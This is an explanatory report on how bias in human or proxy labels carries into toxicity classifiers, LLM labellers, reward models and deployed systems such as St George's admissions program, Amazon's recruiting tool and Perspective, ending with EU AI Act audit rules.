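Garg and colleagues respond by concentrating on comments that raters had labelled harmless, where they expect fewer such cases, and by using templates in which the rest of the sentence determines the label. These steps reduce the problem, but a harmless comment about "black power" could still become toxic if it mentioned "white power" instead, so someone has to read the pairs with the largest gaps.

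### Do artificial sentences give reliable results?

Small changes in a test's wording can alter the measured bias. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 43 variants of five templates for testing toxicity classifiers, keeping the meanings similar. For example, they changed "is" to "can be described as". For the same classifier, the summed gaps in false positive rates fell 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, while the summed gaps in false negative rates rose 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. Rewording the test could easily change which of two models with similar results a developer picks.

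The classifier's results differed between groups with both sets of templates, so the objection applies more to the size of a bias than to its existence. One remedy is to vary the wording. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a test of geographic bias in two recent language models, in case their makers had tuned them to the published questions. Neither model appeared more biased under the four rewordings than with the original text.

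The other remedy is to use real sentences. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024: Perspective and those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They swapped terms for minorities with terms for the corresponding majority in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. With both kinds of text, every service gave higher hate scores to LGBTQIA+ terms than to the majority terms. Terms for Latinos usually scored slightly lower than "white". Results varied more on the real posts, where the surrounding words interact with the swapped term. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

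Hartmann and colleagues also compared error rates on texts about each group. On a set of 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, largely written by a language model, Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. Comparing error rates assumes that the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. Swapping identity terms avoids this assumption but measures only the effect of the swapped terms. Google's service made many errors on texts about Muslims, yet swapping the identity terms had little effect. Related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors.

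### Groups missing from the list

All these tests require someone to decide which groups to check. Garg and colleagues' placeholder method reduced the gap to zero for the 35 terms on its list, but for terms not on the list the gap was 0.090, almost the same as the original classifier's 0.091. The penalty with λ = 5 did slightly better on those terms, with a gap of 0.076.

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar problem with another correction, which uses a list of identity terms. In a test of misogyny detection in English, the correction raised the average subgroup AUC from 0.71 to 0.78. When identity terms were missing from the list, the AUC was 0.69, lower than without any correction.

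Their alternative needs no list. A model like BERT represents each word as a weighted mix of the words in the sentence. If the weights are aⱼ, their entropy is

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ.

Entropy is zero when one word has all the weight, and log 4, or about 1.39, when four words share it equally. Attanasio and colleagues reward high entropy during training so that the model uses more context. This raised the subgroup AUC to 0.80 in English, but in Italian it stayed just below 0.5, no better than guessing. Testers can also use low entropy to find suspicious words that nobody had thought to list.

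The choice of groups to test also matters for current services. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven moderation systems on identical sentences about 125 groups. According to PsyPost, the systems agreed most about groups defined by race, gender or sexual orientation and much less about those defined by education, interests or social class. HateCheck would not detect this disagreement, because it labels attacks on unprotected groups, such as "capitalists", as non-hateful.

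### Results from 2026

Language models now get most of HateCheck right. Wang and Song's *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in September. For all four, the average of accuracy on hateful sentences and accuracy on harmless sentences was above 95%.

They then calculated each group's excess error on the 421 shared templates, separately for hateful and harmless sentences. Excess error is a group's error rate minus the average rate for the other six groups. The separation matters because 325 of the templates are hateful, so a classifier that flagged every sentence about a group would be right 77% of the time. Perspective's accuracy of about 80% for all seven groups in the original study is therefore weak evidence that it treated them equally.

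Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek, the difference was 4.4 points. The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the version about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of distinction in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women. Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and Wang and Song treat them only as the model's stated criteria.

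Some of these swaps may change more than the group named. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, whereas "that trans person" suggests that the group is the reason for the hostility. A model could therefore reasonably classify a threat against "that woman" as personal. This reasoning doesn't justify Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about a group.

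Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the two differences to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and Hy4's excess error for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This raw comparison exaggerated the effect of the identity term itself, because most of the errors came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On the shared templates, the excess in the false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points.

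Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, examined reclaimed slurs in 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. Nearly all the posts came from social media or existing hate speech datasets. They tested four moderation systems, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's Llama Guard 3, and four general-purpose models, most of them older than those in Wang and Song's study. None of the eight reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

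Part of the disagreement may come from the set-up. The annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a post alone often doesn't reveal. Some systems could only label a post unsafe, and Chance and Chang counted this as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, even though something else in the post might have triggered the label.

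## Tests of language models that label text or score answers

Researchers and companies now often use large language models (LLMs) for labelling that human raters used to do. An LLM labeller usually gets no labelled examples. For example, it may receive a definition of toxicity and a comment, and answer "toxic" or "not toxic". *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that 85 of 93 papers on LLM labellers in social science recommended using them, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 did not address checking the model's labels.

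A language model that labels text or scores answers can pass its bias on to other models. The experiments with flipped labels suggest that a classifier trained on a model's labels would pick up errors that follow a pattern. Chatbots can pick up bias from reward models, which score their answers during training. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers in which somebody, usually a crowd worker, has marked the better one. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. If the reward model gives low scores to answers in a dialect, the chatbot learns to avoid that dialect.

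Bias in a language model is harder to trace than bias in a classifier trained only on labelled comments. The model first learns to predict words in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then tune it on sample answers and preferences, and the person who wants the labels writes a prompt. A bias against AAE could come from the pretraining text, from the people who supplied the preferences or from the prompt.

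### Matched names and dialects

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the first experiment, the models read short biographies and answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person described, such as whether they were aggressive or hireable. The biographies came in matched pairs that differed only in a first name, one typical of white Americans and the other of Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arab people. This experiment produced about 4 million judgements.

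The second experiment used 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each written in both mainstream American English and AAE. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for the AAE versions minus the share for the mainstream versions, averaged over the models.

| Question | Mean gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
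| Hireable? | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry? | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

A gap of −0.774 could mean, for example, that the models labeled 90% of the mainstream texts professional and 13% of the AAE ones. Törnberg argues that such a penalty has no linguistic basis, because AAE is rule-governed. But professional tone is partly a matter of convention, and the AAE versions contained forms such as "ain't" and "gon'", which many readers would call informal in any dialect. A third version of each text, in informal English with no link to Black speakers, would have separated a penalty for informality from a penalty for AAE.

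The toxicity gap is harder to justify, since informal grammar doesn't make a message rude. It is also much smaller, and it was measured on 20 pairs of messages. Each model judged every message 50 times, but Törnberg's statistical test counts each pair once because repeated judgements add no new messages.

Names had much smaller effects than dialect. Models labeled people with Black names aggressive 1.2 percentage points more often than people with white names, and self-disciplined 6 points less often. Of 2,964 comparisons between names, 116 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Törnberg's main evidence for stereotyping by name is that the models usually err in the same direction, as 18 of the 19 did for aggression and Black names. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the models came from OpenAI and all 19 were tested on the same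 biographies.

On hireability, the direction reversed. All 19 models called people with Arab names hireable more often than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and people with Black names by 3.1 points. In earlier field experiments, employers had called back applicants with minority names less often. Törnberg suggests that developers tuned their models against the most noticeable bias, a lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily", and overcorrected, while the penalty for AAE survived because dialect is harder to audit.

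Törnberg says only that the results are compatible with this hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after tuning, which the study did not do. The two hireability results also come from different kinds of text, since a self-introduction shows how an applicant writes and a first name does not. A model that scored applicants on their writing and wrongly treated AAE as bad English would penalise the dialect but not the names, even if nobody had corrected it for bias.

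The matched pairs show that the name or dialect changed the answer, but not where the models learned to respond this way. Both texts in a pair had the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain a gap, though different wording might change the gap's size. No people rated the texts, so the gaps can't be compared with human judgements. The earlier experiment in which raters saw a tweet's estimated dialect makes it plausible that the models inherited some of the bias from people, but Törnberg's data are equally consistent with the bias coming from pretraining text or from tuning.

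### Harmless comments that contain "you"

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 1.25 million comments from news sites, part of the collection that crowd workers had labeled for Borkan and colleagues. Most comments had four raters, and Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. They then gave the raters' question and definitions to two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

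Both models flagged far more comments as toxic than the crowd did. Haiku flagged 22%, compared with the crowd's 7.6%. The extra flags were mostly on comments that address somebody. The table shows the share of harmless comments that each labeller flagged, by how often a comment contained "you", "your" or a similar word. Yue and Vance compared each rater with the majority of the comment's other raters. Detoxify is the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments.

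| Labeller | No "you" | Four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.1% | 50.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 16.5% | 51.5% |
| Single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% |

Yue and Vance tested whether comments that say "you" are ruder in a way that the raters overlooked. They looked only at comments on which no rater had reported toxicity, an insult or anything similar, and Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8.3% to 42.9%. For overlooked toxicity to explain this, every rater would have had to miss it in about a third of the comments with four or more such words.

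In another test, Yue and Vance changed only the pronouns in each comment. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". The same change lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5% on about 1,500 replies from deep in discussions, each judged harmless by nearly all of its raters. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the rate from 9.8% to 14.6%, so the word "you" itself causes some of the flags.

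Some of that change may be justified. Toxicity is defined by whether a comment would make a person leave the discussion, and "You're lecturing a fence post" insults the person reading it, while "They're lecturing a fence post" insults somebody else. No human judged the rewritten comments. The crowd's labels are also open to question. Haiku flagged "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater had called toxic, and many people would agree with Haiku's label. The false positive rates in the table are probably somewhat too high for this reason, but flagging the recommendation of an article is clearly a mistake.

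The bias also appeared on other sites. Haiku judged posts from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages by each collection's own definition of abuse, hate speech or personal attacks. It flagged harmless posts containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than harmless posts without it. In conversations between people and chatbots, where most messages address the other party, the word made no difference to Haiku's judgments of toxicity.

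### A false finding about long discussions

Researchers often use toxicity labels to study how arguments develop, and commonly ask whether comments get more toxic deeper in a reply thread. In the news comments, toxicity falls slightly, by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply, when measured with the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points per level when measured with Haiku's.

The pronouns explain most of the difference. People deep in an exchange are usually answering somebody, so they say "you" more. Among harmless comments, the share that contain such a word is 23% at the start of a discussion and 61% six or more replies down. Haiku flags harmless comments with "you" 16.9 percentage points more often than those without. The change in wording alone should therefore raise its false positive rate by about

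(0.61 − 0.23) × 16.9 ≈ 6.4 percentage points

over six or so levels, or roughly one point per level. The measured rise among harmless comments was 1.02 points per level. When Yue and Vance compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, the false rise disappeared. When they rewrote every "you" in a sample of 60,668 comments, two thirds of it did.

The original raters saw each comment alone, so they might have missed hostility that is only recognizable in context. But another group of raters, who saw the preceding comment for 9,903 of the replies, also found that hostility declined slightly with depth. Showing Haiku the preceding comment made the false rise in its ratings larger.

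In repeated samples of 10,000 to 100,000 comments, Haiku's labels led to a different conclusion from the crowd's labels 70% to 100% of the time. Baumann and colleagues found the same problem in many other subjects. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even with the most capable models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on the reference labels. Many of these mistakes were failures to detect a difference, which random labelling errors can also cause, so the 31% is not a measure of bias.

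### Why agreement with human labels misses the bias

Before using an LLM labeller, careful researchers compare its labels with human ones on a few hundred texts. They often report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends on how many errors of each kind the labeller makes, but not on which texts it mislabels.

An example from Yue and Vance makes the difficulty clear. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, with equally many comments at each depth. A labeller finds 80% of the toxic comments. It wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones at depth 0, 6% at depth 1, and so on up to 11% at depth 6. At depth d, the share of all comments that it flags is

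0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × (0.05 + 0.01d) = 0.125 + 0.009d,

so toxicity seems to rise by 0.9 percentage points per level. Kappa is 0.58. Now suppose another labeller wrongly flags 8% of the harmless comments at every depth. It makes the same number of errors and also has a kappa of 0.58, but it correctly reports no rise.

A high kappa does not guarantee that a labeller will measure a trend correctly. Yue and Vance prove that, on the news comments, a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could produce anything from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Real labellers' errors rarely distort a trend that much, and in Yue and Vance's tests no labeller with a kappa of at least 0.6 reversed one. Haiku's kappa was only 0.25, below the 0.43 of a single rater, so a routine check would have raised some doubt about its labels but would not have revealed that its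 errors were tied to the word "you". Among seven language models set to flag as many comments as the crowd, Sonnet's labels agreed most closely with the crowd's but also produced the largest false rise.

Checking the total number of flags is no safer. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gave three small open models 500 tweets, of which 43% were hate speech according to the human labels. One of the models, Zephyr, also labelled exactly 43% as hate speech. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others:

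0.43 × (1 − 0.316) + 0.57 × 0.239 ≈ 0.294 + 0.136 = 0.43.

Zephyr's two kinds of error happened to cancel. Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the tweets that were not hateful. On a separate set of offensive tweets, Zephyr missed 73%. All three models had the same instructions, so the prompt alone can't explain why they erred in opposite directions. Kotte suspects differences in tuning, but the models also differed in pretraining, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

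A better check uses human labels from every part of the data that a study compares. A study of reply depth would need labels for both harmless and toxic comments at each depth. Yue and Vance estimate that about 1,000 human labels, concentrated on the comments that most affect the trend, are enough to rule out the rise that Haiku's labels show.

### Changing the prompt

Yue and Vance tested whether the prompt's wording caused the bias. The raters' definition was a plausible cause because it describes a toxic comment as likely to make "you" leave a discussion. They rewrote the instructions without the second person and explained that any "you" in a comment addressed another reader, but the false rise hardly changed.

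Other changes increased the false rise, which is the difference between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. It was 1.24 points per level with the ordinary prompt and 1.50 when the prompt said that addressing someone is not by itself toxic. Adding eight labelled examples slightly improved agreement with the crowd but increased the false rise to 1.53, and letting Haiku reason at length before answering increased it to 2.07.

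The false rise fell to 0.39 when Haiku instead rated comments from 0 to 100 and Yue and Vance flagged only the highest-rated 7.5%. The prompt and the threshold therefore affect the size of the bias, but none of the wordings they tried explains why it exists.

### Classifiers trained on the crowd's labels

Haiku could have inherited the bias from people if raters themselves tend to penalize the word "you". Ordinary classifiers that other developers trained on the crowd's labels offer a way to check, because they should have learned any strong bias against "you" in those labels. The table gives the change in the false positive rate for each level of reply. The four classifiers flagged as many comments as the crowd did.

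| Labeller | Source of its toxicity labels | Change per level, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | None supplied | +1.02 |
| Single rater | Own judgement | +0.01 |
| Detoxify-unbiased | News comments | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa classifier | News comments and other Jigsaw data | −0.02 |
| DistilBERT classifier | A tenth of the news comments | +0.01 |
| Detoxify | Wikipedia comments | +0.07 |

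The three classifiers trained on labels for the news comments showed almost no trend. The test comments came from the same file as their training data, so the classifiers may have memorized the right answers. Memorization cannot be the main reason for the lack of a trend, however, because the DistilBERT classifier had trained on only a tenth of the file and showed just as little trend.

Haiku therefore seems to have added this bias, at least in comparison with a classifier that learns from the crowd. This conclusion applies only to these raters' toxicity labels. Haiku could have learned its bias against direct address from people who preferred polite, impersonal answers when Anthropic tuned it, or from pretraining text, since insults on the internet often begin with "you". Yue and Vance did not test any model before tuning, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

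Classifiers trained on human labels also show the bias. Detoxify flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words 3.2 times as often as those with none. The seven language models, set to flag the same share of comments, did so 3.3 to 5.1 times as often. Detoxify's bias barely affected the trend with depth because it flagged so few harmless comments. A single rater's rate of flagging rises about 1.7-fold, so raters may pass on a mild bias that some models strengthen. But comments that say "you" may also be borderline rude more often, which would produce the same small rise among raters.

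Yue and Vance did not train a new classifier on Haiku's labels. Such a classifier would probably learn the bias, because Haiku's errors are tied to a word that is easy to detect. A developer who replaced the crowd with Haiku to save money could end up with a classifier that treats replies worse than the one trained on the crowd's labels.

### Reward models and AAE

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models with 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test collection. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A reward model gets the example right if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Five of the 17 were chatbots tuned directly on preferences, without a separate scoring model. For these, the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

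log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π is the probability the tuned chatbot gives to the answer and π_ref the probability it gave before this tuning. An answer scores high if the tuning made it more likely.

Nearly all the examples were in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues translated the prompts and answers into African American English (AAE) with a program that applies rules of grammar and pronunciation, such as leaving out "is". AAE speakers had helped check the rules. All 17 models were less accurate on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model, for example, correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" When the prompt began "What my partner iPhone PIN" and the answers were also in AAE, it preferred the answer "1234".

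They then compared the scores of the same text in each dialect. The effect size in the next table is the average difference between the two scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences. Positive values mean the mainstream version scored higher.

| Comparison | Range over the 17 models |
|---|---|
| RewardBench answers and their AAE translations | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written AAE texts and their mainstream versions | −0.65 to 0.34 |
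| Answers to a prompt in AAE | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Answers to a prompt in mainstream English | 0.39 to 0.96 |

The last two rows concern steering. All 17 models favoured mainstream answers to both kinds of prompt, so they were not simply rewarding answers that matched the user's dialect. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in mainstream English, though Mire and colleagues did not train one to confirm this. The chatbot is more likely to pick up this preference than the drop in accuracy, because the preference always favours mainstream English. Some users may want mainstream answers anyway. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used mainstream English more trustworthy than one that used AAE.

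The second row shows mixed results on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, most of them tweets. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues point out that tweets without a prompt are unusual material for a reward model. The AAE tweets were also the originals, which people had translated into mainstream English, whereas in RewardBench the AAE versions were the translations. Some of the apparent preference for mainstream English may therefore be a preference for original text over translated text.

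The quality of the translations supports this concern. AAE speakers rated the output of the program's pronunciation rules on other texts at 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. In a correct answer about dividing 45 by 9, the program removed the "is" between the last two numbers, so the answer ended "9 5". A reward model could mark down that answer without any bias against AAE. Testing the models on mainstream answers with equally odd spellings would have measured how much of the penalty comes from the oddness.

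These results give little reason to blame prejudiced annotators in particular. RewardBench's preferences came only partly from people. In other examples, an answer was labeled as preferred because it came from a strong language model and the alternative came from a weak one. Mire and colleagues also assumed that preferences stay the same after translation and did not ask AAE speakers to choose again.

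The study examined the training data of the 13 reward models whose data was public. On average, the dialect model that Sap and colleagues had used gave these texts a probability of AAE between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAE texts. This shortage of AAE suggests that the bias comes more from the choice of texts than from the raters' judgement, because annotators who rarely see a dialect have little chance to mark it down. The language models on which the reward models were built may also have acquired a preference for mainstream English in pretraining. Researchers could test whether raters add to the bias by asking people to choose between natural AAE and mainstream versions of the same answers, and then training reward models on their choices.

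## Records of systems in use

Experiments show that a classifier can copy its raters' bias. It is harder to find out whether this has happened to real applicants or patients, because the organisation that runs a program usually decides who may examine it. People discovered the bias in the four systems below in very different ways, and what they could establish depended largely on the kind of access they had.

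### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first round of student selection. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected about three quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone, and offered places to about 70% of those it interviewed. Franglen, who was one of the assessors, studied how he and his colleagues graded applications and wrote rules that imitated their grading.

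The labels were thus the selection panel's gradings, although Franglen fitted the program to them by hand, without machine learning. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that he modified the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program was making the whole initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth.

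William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about discrimination in 1984, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to see Evans using the program. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls asking him to enter the same application first as "male/Caucasian" and then as "female/non Caucasian". The score rose from 19 to 37. Lower scores were better, so the white man would have got an interview and the other candidate a rejection.

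Collier had in effect tried a matched pair on the live program. His result fits the findings of an investigation by the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that dealt with racial discrimination. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three on average. Together these make up the 18-point difference Collier saw.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission the next day. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson write that the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants each year purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995) also gives a figure of 60 in *Figure it out*, but for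 a single year and only for non-Caucasian candidates. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

Lowry and Macpherson say the program reflected existing bias and added none. The high correlation is weak evidence for this. If the program and the panel agreed about 90–95% of applicants, as IEEE Spectrum describes the figure, they disagreed about 100 to 200 people in every 2,000. The program could therefore still have treated the 60 more harshly or less harshly than the panel would have. The way Franglen built the program is better evidence. When colleagues questioned the rules about names and birthplaces, he told them the rules came from data on earlier admissions.

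The makeup of St George's student body did not reveal a problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so by that count it looked fairer than its rivals. Younge explains that many non-Caucasian students had got in through clearing, when British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. About 37% of non-Caucasians entered this way, compared with 11% of Caucasians. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national application form, because the share of minority students means little unless the share of minority applicants is also known.

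IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had put its bias into a program. The argument has some merit, since a program can grade the same application twice under different names, while a human assessor would remember the first attempt. But someone still has to examine the program's rules to find the bias. Collier says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and the Commission found that many of the staff had no idea what it contained.

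### Amazon's recruiting tool

Much less is known about the hiring program that Amazon began developing in 2014. Nearly all of it comes from a Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on the accounts of five anonymous people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The tool gave each candidate one to five stars.

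By 2015 Amazon had realised that its tool did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. The tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon made the models neutral to these terms, but they could still pick up other signs of gender. It had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool also recommended unqualified people, almost at random.

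Amazon's staff, who had full access to the models and the CVs, found the problem. Outsiders have only an article, which doesn't give error rates, the size of the penalty for the word "women's" or the number of people affected. Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems. It said that its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations, so it isn't clear whether anybody missed out on a job because of it.

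Dastin does not specify the labels either. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. They may have copied prejudiced recruiters, but the shortage of women among the applicants does not show that they did. If the label was "hired", and Amazon had hired 10% of 1,000 male applicants and 10% of 100 female ones, the word "women's" would not have helped predict who got the job. A model would then have been unlikely to learn to penalise it, however few women had applied. If Amazon had hired only 5% of the women, the model could have learned the penalty from the hiring decisions.

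The models may also have had no rejected candidates to learn from. A program that looks for CVs resembling those of past applicants or employees will give low scores to anything rare among them. In that case, the word "women's" could count against a candidate even if every recruiter had been fair. The published account doesn't give enough detail to tell which of these happened, but someone with the training file could check.

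### A health program that predicted costs

The labels in the American health program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined used the cost of care as a proxy for illness and did not depend on any rater's opinion. Because a hospital can record costs to the cent, an auditor who compared the labels with the bills would have found no errors.

The researchers found the bias by comparing the program's risk scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. To do this, they needed each patient's score, health information and race. Without an independent measure of health, the program could have looked excellent, because it might predict costs equally well for both racial groups.

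Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of places in the extra-care programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The bias therefore cut their places by 62%, consistent with the estimate by Obermeyer and colleagues that it reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. The commercial software was widely used, and the researchers estimated that such software affected millions of patients.

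The choice of label can change how a program ranks two patients with the same four chronic illnesses. One might see doctors regularly and cost $8,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $5,000. A program trained to predict cost should rank the first patient higher, and it would be correct about the cost. A program trained to predict the number of illnesses should rank them equally, even with the same records and learning method.

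Developers could reduce the disparity in this case by choosing a different column of data as the label, whereas St George's would have needed fairer assessors to get fairer labels. A new label might not remove the whole disparity, though. A count of diagnoses, for example, also depends on access to care, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer of their illnesses recorded.

### Perspective's changing model

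Perspective's labels were crowd workers' judgements of toxicity. Outsiders could detect its bias, including its high scores for harmless mentions of gay people, because Jigsaw let approved users score any text for free. Jigsaw did not give them the model's weights (the numbers set in training) or any record of who the crowd workers were.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions or listing the changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of texts for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Rescoring a benchmark also changed the ranking of its 37 language models.

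Such changes make it hard to follow a bias over time. Suppose an auditor found that a friendly greeting in African American English scored 0.7 in one year and 0.3 three years later. Jigsaw might have corrected a bias against the dialect, or the new version might score everything lower. Because the old version is gone, the auditor can find out which only if they also scored comparable greetings in mainstream English both times.

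Errors in Perspective could also spread to other systems. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used the service. In 29, researchers used it to filter training text for language models, and in 61 to evaluate language models. If the filter wrongly discards friendly posts in AAE, a model trained on the rest will see less of the dialect. Scoring that model's answers with Perspective would not reveal the loss, because answers without AAE would not trigger these errors.

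Jigsaw attributes the closure of Perspective to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive includes an identifier for each text but not the texts themselves, some of which may no longer be available from their original sources.

Researchers will still be able to compare the archived scores for different groups. They will not be able to score new sentences, which rules out testing new matched pairs, reworded templates or groups missing from the archive. They also won't be able to recheck published scores that aren't in the archive. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions, which would make new tests possible, and the raters' instructions, which would help explain the biases already measured.

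These failures do not show that Perspective is worse than its competitors. Hartmann and colleagues point out that they are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published training data and evaluations of its own model's bias. OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, offers its current model under a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

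These cases can't be used to estimate how often classifiers inherit bias. That would require knowing how many systems people had examined closely enough to notice bias, including those where they found none, and audits that find no bias seldom make the news. The famous cases are also likely to be worse than average, since large disparities are easier to notice and more worth reporting.

Many biased systems may never come to light. Collier's discovery depended on an open door. His colleagues then ostracised him and told him he would never become a professor, although he eventually did. Others who saw this would have had good reason to keep quiet. Rejected candidates are even less able to expose bias, because they might never know that an employer had used a program, as a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin.

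Lowry and Macpherson found it worrying that St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools, since this raised the question of what the other schools were doing. That question could not be answered from the St George's investigation.

### What auditors may see, and the EU's rules

Outsiders can test a public moderation service by sending it sentences, as they did with Perspective. If a developer publishes a classifier's weights, outsiders can also keep a copy and repeat the test years later. Hiring and admissions programs are harder to examine because outsiders usually cannot submit test applications freely or see the scores.

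The European Union's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and correct it. The high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III include recruitment and admission to education. As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

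The delay is partly due to late technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

Many existing systems will be exempt from the duty for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a hiring tool bought in 2027 without the rules applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

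The company that provides the system bears this duty, but it does not have to make the training data public. Public bodies that enforce equality law can request the documentation the Act requires, through the national authority that supervises the market. A modern counterpart of the Commission for Racial Equality could therefore ask for a provider's files without waiting for a whistleblower. The article does not give the same access to academics, journalists or rejected applicants.

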